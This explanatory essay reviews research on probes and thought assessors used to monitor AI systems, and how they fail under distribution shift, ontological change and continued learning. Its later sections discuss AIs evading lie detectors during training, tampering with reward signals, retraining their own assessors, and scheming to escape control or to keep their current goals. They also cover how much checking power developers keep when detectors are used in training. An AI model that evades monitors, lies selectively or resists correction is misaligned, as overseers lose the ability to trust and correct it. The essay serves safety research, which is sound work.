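Byrnes imagines a very powerful AI whose plan an assessor rates as almost certain not to break any human norms. He asks whether to trust that label. The assessor may have done well in testing, but the plan may be unlike anything in the tests, and the AI may have changed since. Researchers call any difference between an assessor's training cases and the cases it is later used on a distribution shift.

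### Is this the inner alignment problem?

Byrnes answers that his question is essentially the problem of inner alignment, a term he defines in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives high rewards when the AI does what the designers intended. Inner alignment means that the value function the AI learns rates a plan by the reward the plan would really bring. If an AI loses reward whenever it breaks a norm, but gives a high rating to some new way of breaking one, its inner alignment has failed. (The terms come from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about a slightly different case, in which training produces a system with goals of its own, as evolution produced people.)

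The value function is a Thought Assessor. Like an assessor for norm violations, it has to rate thoughts for which no signal has arrived. Many functions fit the same past signals but rate new thoughts differently. This problem arises whether an assessor shapes the AI's motives or only informs the programmers, so to this extent the equivalence holds for a monitor too.

However, a mistake in the value function makes the AI want the wrong things, while a mistake in a monitor leaves the AI's motives unchanged but makes the developers misjudge them. A monitor can therefore be good or bad whatever the AI's motives are.

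Byrnes points out that a value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate a plan to hack into the reward system and turn the reward up very highly. Designers therefore don't want perfect accuracy, even though inaccuracy in the value function is what inner misalignment means. A monitor doesn't create this dilemma, because its output doesn't make any plan attractive. But even a perfect monitor only predicts its training labels, which may be wrong.

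### Thoughts unlike the training examples

According to Byrnes, a value function can only rate a new idea by matching pieces of it to older thoughts. Suppose an AI that runs an office thinks of delaying a safety inspection by booking every free appointment the inspector has. Booking appointments was harmless in all the training examples, so an assessor might rate this plan harmless too. Byrnes considers this problem especially severe for AGI, because coming up with new ideas is the essence of intelligence, and an assessor is most likely to misjudge new ideas.

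Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found probes relying on such pieces. They trained probes on seven language models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same collections. On two other collections of malicious prompts, no probe detected more than 44% of the prompts, and one probe on Gemma-3-27B detected 0% of one collection and 1.2% of the other.

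The probes had mostly learned how malicious prompts are phrased. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless versions malicious. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

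The 0% detection rate may understate how well the probes worked. Every malicious prompt scored below a fixed threshold, but those prompts might still have scored higher than harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would have helped. The main probes also read only the last token at the last layer, which other experiments suggest is a poor choice.

In one of those experiments, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They discarded the answers that a probe rated least reliable and measured how much this raised the accuracy of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding answers at random. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

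| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

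The model's own confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, needs no training data, so its result is the same in every row. The middle-layer probe beat this confidence measure only on familiar data. The choice of layer made a difference of 0.09 on familiar data but 0.49 in the fourth row, so someone who tested only on familiar data could easily have picked the wrong layer.

With long answers, the middle-layer probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. New probes trained on each dataset still worked well, so the activations still contained information about correctness but encoded it differently.

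Some probes hold up better. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a frozen probe that detects when a model mixes up which items in a text belong together. When the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the amount of distracting material, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models. With two changes at once, it did so on five of the six. This probe may have held up better because detecting one specific error is a much narrower task than judging answers on any subject.

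How new situations differ from the training examples also matters. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trained deception probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the system prompt made one of them deceptive. Four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.95 on a new dataset built the same way. On role-playing examples, where the deception was in the answers themselves, the best AUC was 0.71. Goldowsky-Dill's probe had an AUC of 0.96 on those examples with Llama-3.3-70B, so a larger model may help.

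Probes can transfer better to a new language than to longer texts. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, the slipping of instructions into a model's input to hijack it. The AUC was 0.98 on Turkish translations, but only 0.77 when probes trained on short texts were tested on 4,000-token documents, where a word-counting classifier scored 0.84. Kramár and colleagues, whose Gemini probes also performed poorly on long inputs, note that language models themselves have trouble with such inputs.

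### When the system's concepts change

Byrnes borrows the term "ontological crisis" for when part of an AI's model of the world has to be rebuilt on a new foundation. His human example is a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing that heaven exists. Similarly, an AI might have the goal of doing what its user wants, and at first represent the user as a single rational agent. If it later learns that people have contradictory wishes that depend on the situation, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to.

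An assessor trained on the old concept has the same problem. Suppose it learned to detect "this goes against what the user wants" from examples in which the user wanted one thing. If the AI now represents the user as wanting both to finish a report and to go to bed, there may be no correct label for a plan to keep the user working. More examples of the old kind wouldn't help, because none of them would involve the new distinction.

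Nobody can tell in advance when such a crisis will happen. Byrnes imagines an AI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, then reads a philosophy book and concludes that everything has a mind. As it adapts its old values to this new belief, it stops valuing human lives more than rocks.

That would be hard to stage in a laboratory. The closest experiment may be one from Google DeepMind, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with both answers filled in and trained a probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to detect which answer was factual. They summarised its performance as a margin:

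margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ is the false one. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do.

In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day", and the margin turned negative within a few exchanges. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer Gemma was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, and the trick no longer worked on the resulting probe. They then replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness, and another in which a model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin hardly changed for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation.

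Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after the second conversation, so the probe's labels changed along with the model's answers. A lie detector based on this probe would have labelled the false answers factual.

Lampinen and colleagues think that the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the margin rose and fell depending on whose turn it was. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. This makes the result weaker evidence about ontological crises, which would presumably last, but it still shows that the relation between a direction and the truth can reverse without any change to the model's weights. The reversals were weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so larger models may be more prone to them.

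### When the system learns and the assessor stays frozen

Under Byrnes's plan, the Thought Assessors stay frozen after training while the AI keeps learning. He worries that the AI's model of the world might change so much that a frozen assessor responds to something unrelated to its label.

For example, suppose an AI has two activations, which are near (2, 0) for harmful thoughts and near (−2, 0) for harmless ones. The probe uses the first activation as its score and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. Further learning then rotates the AI's representation by an angle θ, so a harmful thought that was at (2, 0) moves to (2 cos θ, 2 sin θ).

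| Rotation | Activations for the harmful thought | Frozen probe's score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| 30° | (1.73, 1) | 1.73 | Yes |
| 75° | (0.52, 1.93) | 0.52 | No |
| 90° | (0, 2) | 0 | No |
| 150° | (−1.73, 1) | −1.73 | No |

At 75°, harmless thoughts score −0.52, so lowering the threshold to 0 would fix the probe. At 90°, all thoughts score 0, so no threshold works. At 150°, the harmless thoughts score 1.73 and trigger the alarm instead. The two groups are still as far apart as they were at the start, so a new probe would do as well as the old one did then.

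Activations can also shift without rotating. If further learning subtracts 1.5 from the first number of every activation, harmful thoughts score 0.5 and harmless ones −3.5. The AUC is still 1, but the alarm never goes off because even the harmful thoughts score below its threshold.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of shift. As researchers fine-tuned a model, a frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless text, until the probe no longer flagged any harmful text. Probes that the researchers kept retraining could still separate the two groups, but they rotated by up to about 90° as the model changed. But the researchers trained the model against the probes, so ordinary learning may do much less damage.

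*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested more ordinary training. The researcher trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had been through only the first stage of training. The researcher then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, its developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

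The reason is partly mathematical. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their averages *d* widths (standard deviations) apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the simplest case, rotating the representation by θ multiplies *d* by cos θ. For one of the successors, a probe trained on that model had an AUC of 0.923, which makes *d* about 2.02. The rotation was 31.2°, so *d* should fall to about 1.72 for the old probe, and the AUC to about 0.89. The measured AUC was 0.903. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation on the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the formula predicts 82% to 86%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

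The thresholds were less stable. On another collection of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them. Even when only the data changed, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% in the second.

A probe needs translating before it can be used on an unrelated model, because the two models' activations have different meanings and may differ in number. Alpman and Altun ran pairs of models on the same 600 neutral sentences, calculated the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. This required no labels. They tested six models from four families. For three properties of the text, including whether a request was unsafe, the translated probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the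 above-chance AUC (the part above 0.5) achieved by similar probes trained on the new model.

The transferred probes did worse at predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The type of probe that transferred best had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for one trained on the new model. For probes trained by logistic regression, the standard method, the AUC was 0.62 compared with 0.82. Different models change their answers on different prompts, so the correct label for a prompt can depend on the model. A deception probe would have the same problem, since it is also meant to detect something about the model itself.

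The most accurate probe on one model may not transfer best to the next. When Alpman and Altun moved probes for unsafe requests between models, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.91. A simpler probe, which uses the direction from the average harmless example to the average harmful one, had an AUC of 0.97.

### Recognising an edge case

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch an AI's thoughts and detect an edge case, meaning a situation in which its learned concepts and preferences break down. The program wouldn't have to understand the thought. He suggests four possible signs:

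- The assessors' predictions become very uncertain.
- Different assessors disagree in new and unexpected ways.
- The AI's evaluation of a plan flips between better and worse than expected as it attends to different aspects, as if it felt torn.
- The AI's model of the world settles into a state that it would have considered very improbable.

An ordinary probe's uncertainty is a poor warning that an activation is unlike the training data, because the probe can be more confident about unfamiliar activations than about typical ones. Its output σ(*z*) is near 0.5 only when the weighted sum *z* is near 0. If typical harmful examples have a *z* of 2, the probe gives them a 0.88 probability of being harmful. An activation three times as far from the boundary has a *z* of 6 and gets 0.998, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

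If the assessors all learned from the same misleading examples and agree on the wrong label, checking for disagreement won't reveal the error. Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a group of linear probes didn't always work well on new data.

The flipping that Byrnes describes resembles the repeated rise and fall of the probe's margin in the scripted argument about consciousness. A program could have used these swings as a warning that the probe was not tracking the truth. A single lasting reversal, such as an ontological crisis might cause, would not give this warning.

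Researchers have tested the fourth sign most directly, by measuring how unusual a set of activations is. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

*d*(*h*) = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training activations, and Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose two activations vary independently around 0, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. The point (10, 0) then has a distance of 1, and (0, 5) has a distance of 5. The second point is much more unusual, even though it is closer to the average in ordinary distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that measures each prompt's distance from the average safe prompt and from the average unsafe one. It treats the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances are above a threshold.

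*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared this measure with many others on "Alice" and "Bob" models like Mallen's. The detectors learned from easy questions with names like Alice's, then had to flag the error-prone mode on harder questions. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It also needed a batch of unlabelled test data, which nobody would have the first time a new kind of thought appeared.

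On several of Llama's tasks, the detectors did little better than chance, and no detector worked on all models and tasks. Replacing the two names with 32 made detection harder on most tasks, so some of the earlier success had come from recognising "Alice". The detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so trying several helped less than one might hope.

A more powerful approach would be to train a model of which activations are normal. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a model that can generate realistic activations, and suggests that a high error from this model might reveal unusual ones. Unusual activations are close to Byrnes's improbable state, but the paper leaves detecting them for future work.

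Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar activations would sometimes misjudge whether a label is wrong. In the two-activation example, a rotation of 30° leaves the probe working but moves the harmful thoughts in a direction along which activations had hardly varied before, so the Mahalanobis distance could be very large and trigger a false alarm. The detector could also miss a wrong label, because the plan to fill the inspector's diary might produce very ordinary activations.

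### Retraining, asking and refusing

Replacing an outdated probe may take only a few dozen new labels. Alpman and Altun found that a translated probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 labelled examples when the task was detecting unsafe requests, and on 57 when it was judging whether a maths problem was hard. Even a few dozen labels may be hard to get for deception, because verified ones are scarce. After an ontological crisis, people would also have to decide what the right labels are.

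Another option is to train separate probes for different situations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general deception probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results, which biases the higher figure upward. Experiments on synthetic data suggested that this figure is still achievable when the type is known in advance, but the type can't be known in advance for a thought that nobody foresaw.

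The developers could instead stop the AI at each edge case and ask a person. Byrnes describes a program that shuts the AI down and prints its activations, so that programmers can work out what it was thinking and assign a value to the thought. He finds this unrealistic because it needs much better interpretability tools than he expects to have. With an image classifier, the programmers could look at the picture, but an AI's thought may be far harder to show to anyone. Human review would also take a lot of time. If a detector stops 1% of a million interactions a day and each takes five minutes to review, that is 833 hours of work a day, enough to occupy more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts.

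An AI that wanted to ask for clarification could do some of this work itself by explaining its own thoughts. Byrnes objects that the wish to ask is another learned preference, with edge cases of its own. The AI might not know what to do if its supervisor were drunk or dead, or whether it was asking a leading question. Paul Christiano has argued that an AI that wants to be helpful would keep correcting its preferences in directions people approve of. Byrnes is uncertain but leans pessimistic, because a small error in what the AI takes "helpful" to mean might also affect how it corrects itself.

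The simplest response is to treat any thought that triggers the detector as bad, so that the AI drops it. Byrnes argues that an AI paralysed by indecision is fairly harmless unless it is handling an emergency, such as a burning aeroplane. But it may also be useless. If a project takes 200 thoughts, and the detector wrongly stops 2% of harmless thoughts independently of one another, fewer than 2% of harmless projects get through (0.98²⁰⁰). To let 90% through, the detector would have to stop only about one harmless thought in 1,900.

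Byrnes would accept an AI that is too cautious for emergencies if it could still do slow work, such as designing a safer successor. If it were too cautious to do anything, he expects its programmers would keep reducing its caution until the AI became useful, and he doesn't know whether the remaining caution would be enough.

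## What happens when the labels are used to reward or steer the system?

An assessor that only reports doesn't change the system it observes, but developers may want to use its labels to change the system. They can have the system drop any plan with a bad label, as in the reweighting example, where a higher norm weight made an AI give up a plan. They can also use the label as a reward, so that training makes badly labelled thoughts rarer.

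Using the labels to reward or steer the system favours thoughts that score well, whether they do so because they are harmless or because the assessor is wrong about them. Once the system chooses plans by their labels, it is in effect searching for the assessor's mistakes.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an AI thinks up plans whose real worth to its developers follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An assessor scores every plan correctly except for one in 1,000, which it scores 10 points too high. The AI carries out the plan with the highest score. The table shows the average result for the winning plan.

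| Candidate plans | Score | Real worth | Assessor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 7.69 | 1.37 | 6.32 |
| 10,000 | 11.50 | 1.50 | 10.00 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 gives the developers a better plan. Among 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance of at least one overrated plan, which will beat all the correctly scored ones even if it is mediocre. The winner's score more than doubles while its real worth falls. Tests might not reveal this, since checking the assessor on 200 random plans would have an 82% chance of finding no errors.

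Rare, large errors do the most damage. If the errors instead followed a bell curve as wide as that of the real values, then on average half of the winning score would be error, however many candidates there were, but the winner's real value would still rise from 1.1 with 10 candidates to 2.3 with 1,000.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A reader of Byrnes's *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) recommended a statistical remedy: estimate each score's uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from the score before comparing plans. The AI would then have a reason to investigate a doubtful plan cautiously before trying it. But the remedy works only if the overrated plans also have unusually uncertain scores, and an ordinary probe can give its most confident scores to activations unlike any in its training data.

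### Two parts that learn from different signals

In Byrnes's model of the brain, this kind of search goes on all the time. The Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with high valence, while the Thought Assessors learn to predict signals from the Steering Subsystem, even when those predictions are unwelcome. Byrnes describes the two as working at cross-purposes. Once, when his boss yelled at him, he very much did not want to cry, but his assessors signaled that it was time to cry, and he did.

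The Thought Generator has no direct control over the assessors, which gives the labels some protection. But searching for thoughts with high valence also selects for thoughts that make the assessors miscalculate. Byrnes thinks that someone who hates an activity could probably learn to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time. An AI might deliberately retrain its assessors in the same way. An assessor learns to associate the real signal with whatever thought is active when it arrives, so an AI that expected a punishment could try to think about something else at that moment. It might also hack into its own software and change the assessors directly.

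*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* gives two reasons why an AI might want to interfere. It could want to obey the law but dislike having that desire, as people sometimes dislike their own desires. Or it could want to keep its present goals. For example, an AI that wants to cure cancer will expect less progress on cancer if someone changes what it wants.

Early in training, an AI is too incompetent to interfere. Later, its developers need it to accept corrections willingly. Byrnes calls the transition between these two stages terrifying, and he doubts that anyone could make it impossible for a highly capable AI to interfere.

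### Why perfect predictions would not help

Wireheading is the extreme form of interference. The name refers to the electrical brain stimulation that Olds and Milner found rewarding in rats. When rats could turn on the current with a lever, some pressed it for 24 hours without stopping to eat or rest, until they collapsed. An AI could do something similar by hacking its own reward signal. If its reward depended on an honesty label, it could rewrite the honesty assessor instead of being honest.

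Byrnes describes a Catch-22 for an AI that could get a reward of 1,000 by tampering. If its valence assessor predicts that reward correctly, the AI will tamper. If the assessor rates tampering at −5, the AI will keep working, but only because the assessor is inaccurate, which counts as inner misalignment.

Byrnes proposes judging a change to the valence assessor by whether it brings the AI's motives closer to what the designers intended, rather than by whether it makes the assessor more accurate. By this criterion, a change that makes tampering more attractive is bad even though it improves the predictions. The criterion identifies the update to prevent, but Byrnes has no method for preventing it, and the standard learning rule would make it automatically. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single accidental reward of 1,000 would raise the value of tampering from −5 to about 96.

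An AI that has never tampered with its reward is less likely to do so, because it judges plans by its assessors' current settings. It may know that tampering would bring an enormous reward and still find the idea unappealing, as Byrnes does with the idea of taking cocaine. He expects a brain-like AGI to have some desire for high reward by default, among other desires. That could still be dangerous, because the AI would foresee its programmers undoing the tampering and might plan to take control of the power grid first.

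### Should rewards depend on thoughts?

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a general objection to using labels as a reward in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In item 27, he warns that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he writes. He doesn't say how large each effect is, which a developer would need to know before deciding whether to use the labels this way.

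The same list also warns against judging an AI by its behaviour, since an AI that understands its situation can behave in whatever way will deceive its developers. Byrnes agrees that many plans to reward thoughts will fail for Yudkowsky's reason, but he thinks that rewarding only behaviour is hopeless. He calls such rewards "behaviorist". They include nearly all the rewards in use, from winning at chess to getting a high rating for a chatbot's reply. He argues that they will eventually produce an AI that schemes, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control:

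1. An AI can learn to follow a rule only by sometimes breaking it and losing reward.
2. No monitor catches every violation, so some violations bring reward.
3. The reward therefore supports "follow the rules" inconsistently, and "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" consistently. Over time, the AI ends up with the second motive.
4. That motive extends to much larger violations. A secret copy of the AI on the internet could gather money and computing power to help with almost any goal, so the AI would want to make one if it were sure of not getting caught.

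A calculation supports the middle steps. Suppose a truthful reply earns 1, an undetected lie earns 2 and a detected lie earns −1, and a monitor catches 90% of lies. An AI that always lies earns an average of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.7, compared with 1 for always telling the truth. But if it can recognise the one situation in ten where a lie would succeed, and lies only there, it earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. If the monitor catches 99% of lies, the advantage of selective lying falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the AI has few successful lies to learn from. Some incentive to lie selectively always remains, but training may never find that strategy, and Byrnes grants that reinforcement learning often misses the best one.

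He doesn't think a preference for simple rules would prevent this. Existing systems can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, and "except when nobody will notice" is the same sort of exception. He also doubts that developers could remove the motive by staging fake opportunities and punishing an AI that takes them. A prisoner caught in several escape attempts still wants to leave. The punishments have only taught him which opportunities are real, so if the guards later die in a riot and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on it.

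The last step is less certain. Rohin, a commenter, objected that monitors don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. He also complained that Byrnes assumed a hostile AI would have flawless abilities while the AI systems meant to catch it would have weaknesses. Byrnes accepted that good monitors might stop an AI from drifting very far, but not that they would stop it from wanting to escape. He compared such an AI to a child who enjoys climbing a play structure and sincerely wants to go to outer space.

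Another objection was that developers reward what an AI does over a limited period, so it would learn to seek power only if doing so brought reward within that period. Byrnes replied that people plan over much longer periods than their experience of rewards covers, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. These analogies make the last step plausible for an AI that plans well and gained most of its competence through reinforcement learning, and Byrnes limits his argument to such systems.

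Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show that rewarding thoughts would work. A reader pointed out that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" also fits an imperfect reward based on thoughts. Getting away with it would then include faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. Curiosity, for example, is already a reward that depends on what an AI is thinking, and he expects it to make safety harder. He admits the post doesn't explain how his pessimistic argument fails for the kinds of thought-based reward he favours.

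His main reason for hope is that people manage it. He believes that human drives related to morality and self-image depend on crude readings of thoughts, and he describes himself as unusually scrupulous. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. Fear of getting caught would not by itself restrain an AI that could lie without risk. But he also worries about getting caught when the other person wouldn't much mind, and annoying people with an opinion he is sure of hardly bothers him. He concludes that he mostly cares about living up to his idea of himself as honest. However, one person's introspection is weak evidence, and plenty of people lie when they expect to get away with it.

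### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the examples, using the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

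The researchers then simulated people choosing between the two replies in the remaining examples. If the probe flagged a lie, a more careful reviewer would expose it. As in the calculation above, the rewards were 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. With these rewards, the simulated people chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time.

They used two methods to train models on these choices. In GRPO, the model writes eight replies to each prompt, and training makes the replies with the highest rewards more likely. A second model, trained on the choices, predicts the rewards. In DPO, the model learns directly from the existing pairs, without writing any replies during training. The table shows results for three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts.

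| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Replies that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave found that the probe's detection rate mattered most for GRPO. When the rate fell below about 70%, more than 85% of the replies were lies. Even with a probe that caught only 57% of lies, lying indiscriminately would have brought an average reward of 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29, compared with 1 for telling the truth. The model in the second row could gain from lying almost all the time because it had learned to tell lies that the probe missed.

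With DPO, fewer than 25% of replies were lies at realistic detection rates. A model trained this way gets no feedback on which of its own lies would evade the probe, so it has trouble learning to evade it. But the original Llama model lied in 22% of its replies on this dataset, so the 15% in the table is only a modest improvement.

The third condition was how closely the model had to stay to an honest starting point. GRPO maximises

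*J* = *R* − β*D*

Here *R* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for moving. When the probe caught about 70% of lies and β was below 0.05, around 90% of replies were undetected lies. As β increased, lying fell towards zero. But a model that a high β keeps close to its starting point can't learn much else, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that such penalties are practical for the largest models.

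Better detection also brings more false alarms. Catching about 91% of lies meant wrongly flagging 1% of truthful replies, and catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10%. False alarms matter more if developers save money by treating every flagged reply as a lie without reviewing it carefully. In a preliminary test of this shortcut, lying became more common again when the probe caught more than 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms revealed what the probe responds to.

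The results don't settle whether larger models would be safer. Tests on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend. Probes were slightly more accurate on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a better reward predictor to simulate a more capable learner, training generally produced more lying at the same detection rate.

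The experiment tests Yudkowsky's objection only indirectly. The probe read the activations of the original Llama model as it processed each reply, so a model in training could evade the probe by changing its wording, without hiding its own thoughts. Other researchers have found that trained systems became unreadable to the monitors used against them. The lies were also easy to define, because each directly contradicted the background facts, and the training and test examples came from the same collection. Real deception would be harder to detect, and a probe that caught 90% of lies in the laboratory might well catch fewer than 70% in use.

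### Keeping some assessors out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who train with a detector keep other monitors out of training and use them to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), Matt MacDermott argues that training against a detector of bad motives is doomed, but that using one to check a finished system is a good idea.

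Suppose half of all training runs produce an AI with the intended motives. A detector passes 90% of these, and also passes 20% of the others by mistake. The developers throw away any AI that fails and start again with a fresh run. The first AI to pass then has the intended motives with a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

The number of failed attempts makes no difference, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. If the developers instead trained each AI until it passed, passing could become meaningless, and the probability could fall back to 50%.

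The method works only if the developers accept the first AI that passes. If they made 1,000 systems and kept the one with the highest score, they would again be selecting for the detector's errors. The method also depends on how often training produces the intended motives. If only 1% of runs did, only about 4% of the AIs that passed would have them.

Training a large model is too expensive to keep repeating without changes, so developers would look at what went wrong, change something and try again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI earned points by going round in circles while on fire. Its programmers could fix that by rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course, and anyone could see whether the fix had worked. But when a label is the only sign of a bad motive, developers can't tell whether a change has removed the motive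 or hidden it.

Suppose each change has a 10% chance of removing a deceptive motive and a 5% chance of hiding it from the held-out assessor. If the developers stop making changes once the assessor no longer detects the motive, they will approve an AI that is still deceptive one time in three. If they favour the kinds of change that lowered the score before, they may end up choosing more changes that hide the motive. If the chance of hiding it rose to 20% and the chance of removing it stayed at 10%, they would approve a deceptive AI two times in three.

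This pressure is much weaker than in direct training. If the developers learn only "pass" or "fail" in each of twenty rounds, they get at most 20 bits of information about the assessor, whereas GRPO scored 150,000 replies in the lie-detector experiment. Developers who study detailed scores every day learn much more, which makes the assessor less independent.

A held-out assessor also needs to make different mistakes from the assessors used in training. If both learned from the same labels, they may miss the same lies, and training a model against one could make the other less effective. Researchers could measure this by training a model against one of several assessors, then checking how much worse the others became at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

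Opinions differ on whether to keep the best assessors in reserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which discusses monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), argues that training against imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce that behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers training against detectors more useful when the detectors are more robust. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training already uses many measures related to good motives. It recommends training on some measures and reserving others, because the measures left out of training determine what developers can still check. Verified examples of deception are so scarce that a company might have only one good deception assessor and have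 to choose between using it in training and reserving it for checks.

A capable AI could bring the pressure back by itself, even if the assessor doesn't affect the reward. If the AI knows that an alarm will lead its programmers to edit it in a way that interferes with its goals, avoiding the alarm becomes part of a good plan. Byrnes compares this to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It is unclear how well an AI could control an assessor's readings, since in Byrnes's model the Thought Generator can influence the assessors only indirectly.

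Even when everyone believes an alarm, the developers still have to work out what to do next. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's list that people could know a moderately capable AI is planning to kill people and still not know how to build a more capable one that isn't. If the company shelves its system, a competitor may release a dangerous one anyway, so the company's developers would be under great pressure to keep making changes until the alarm stopped.
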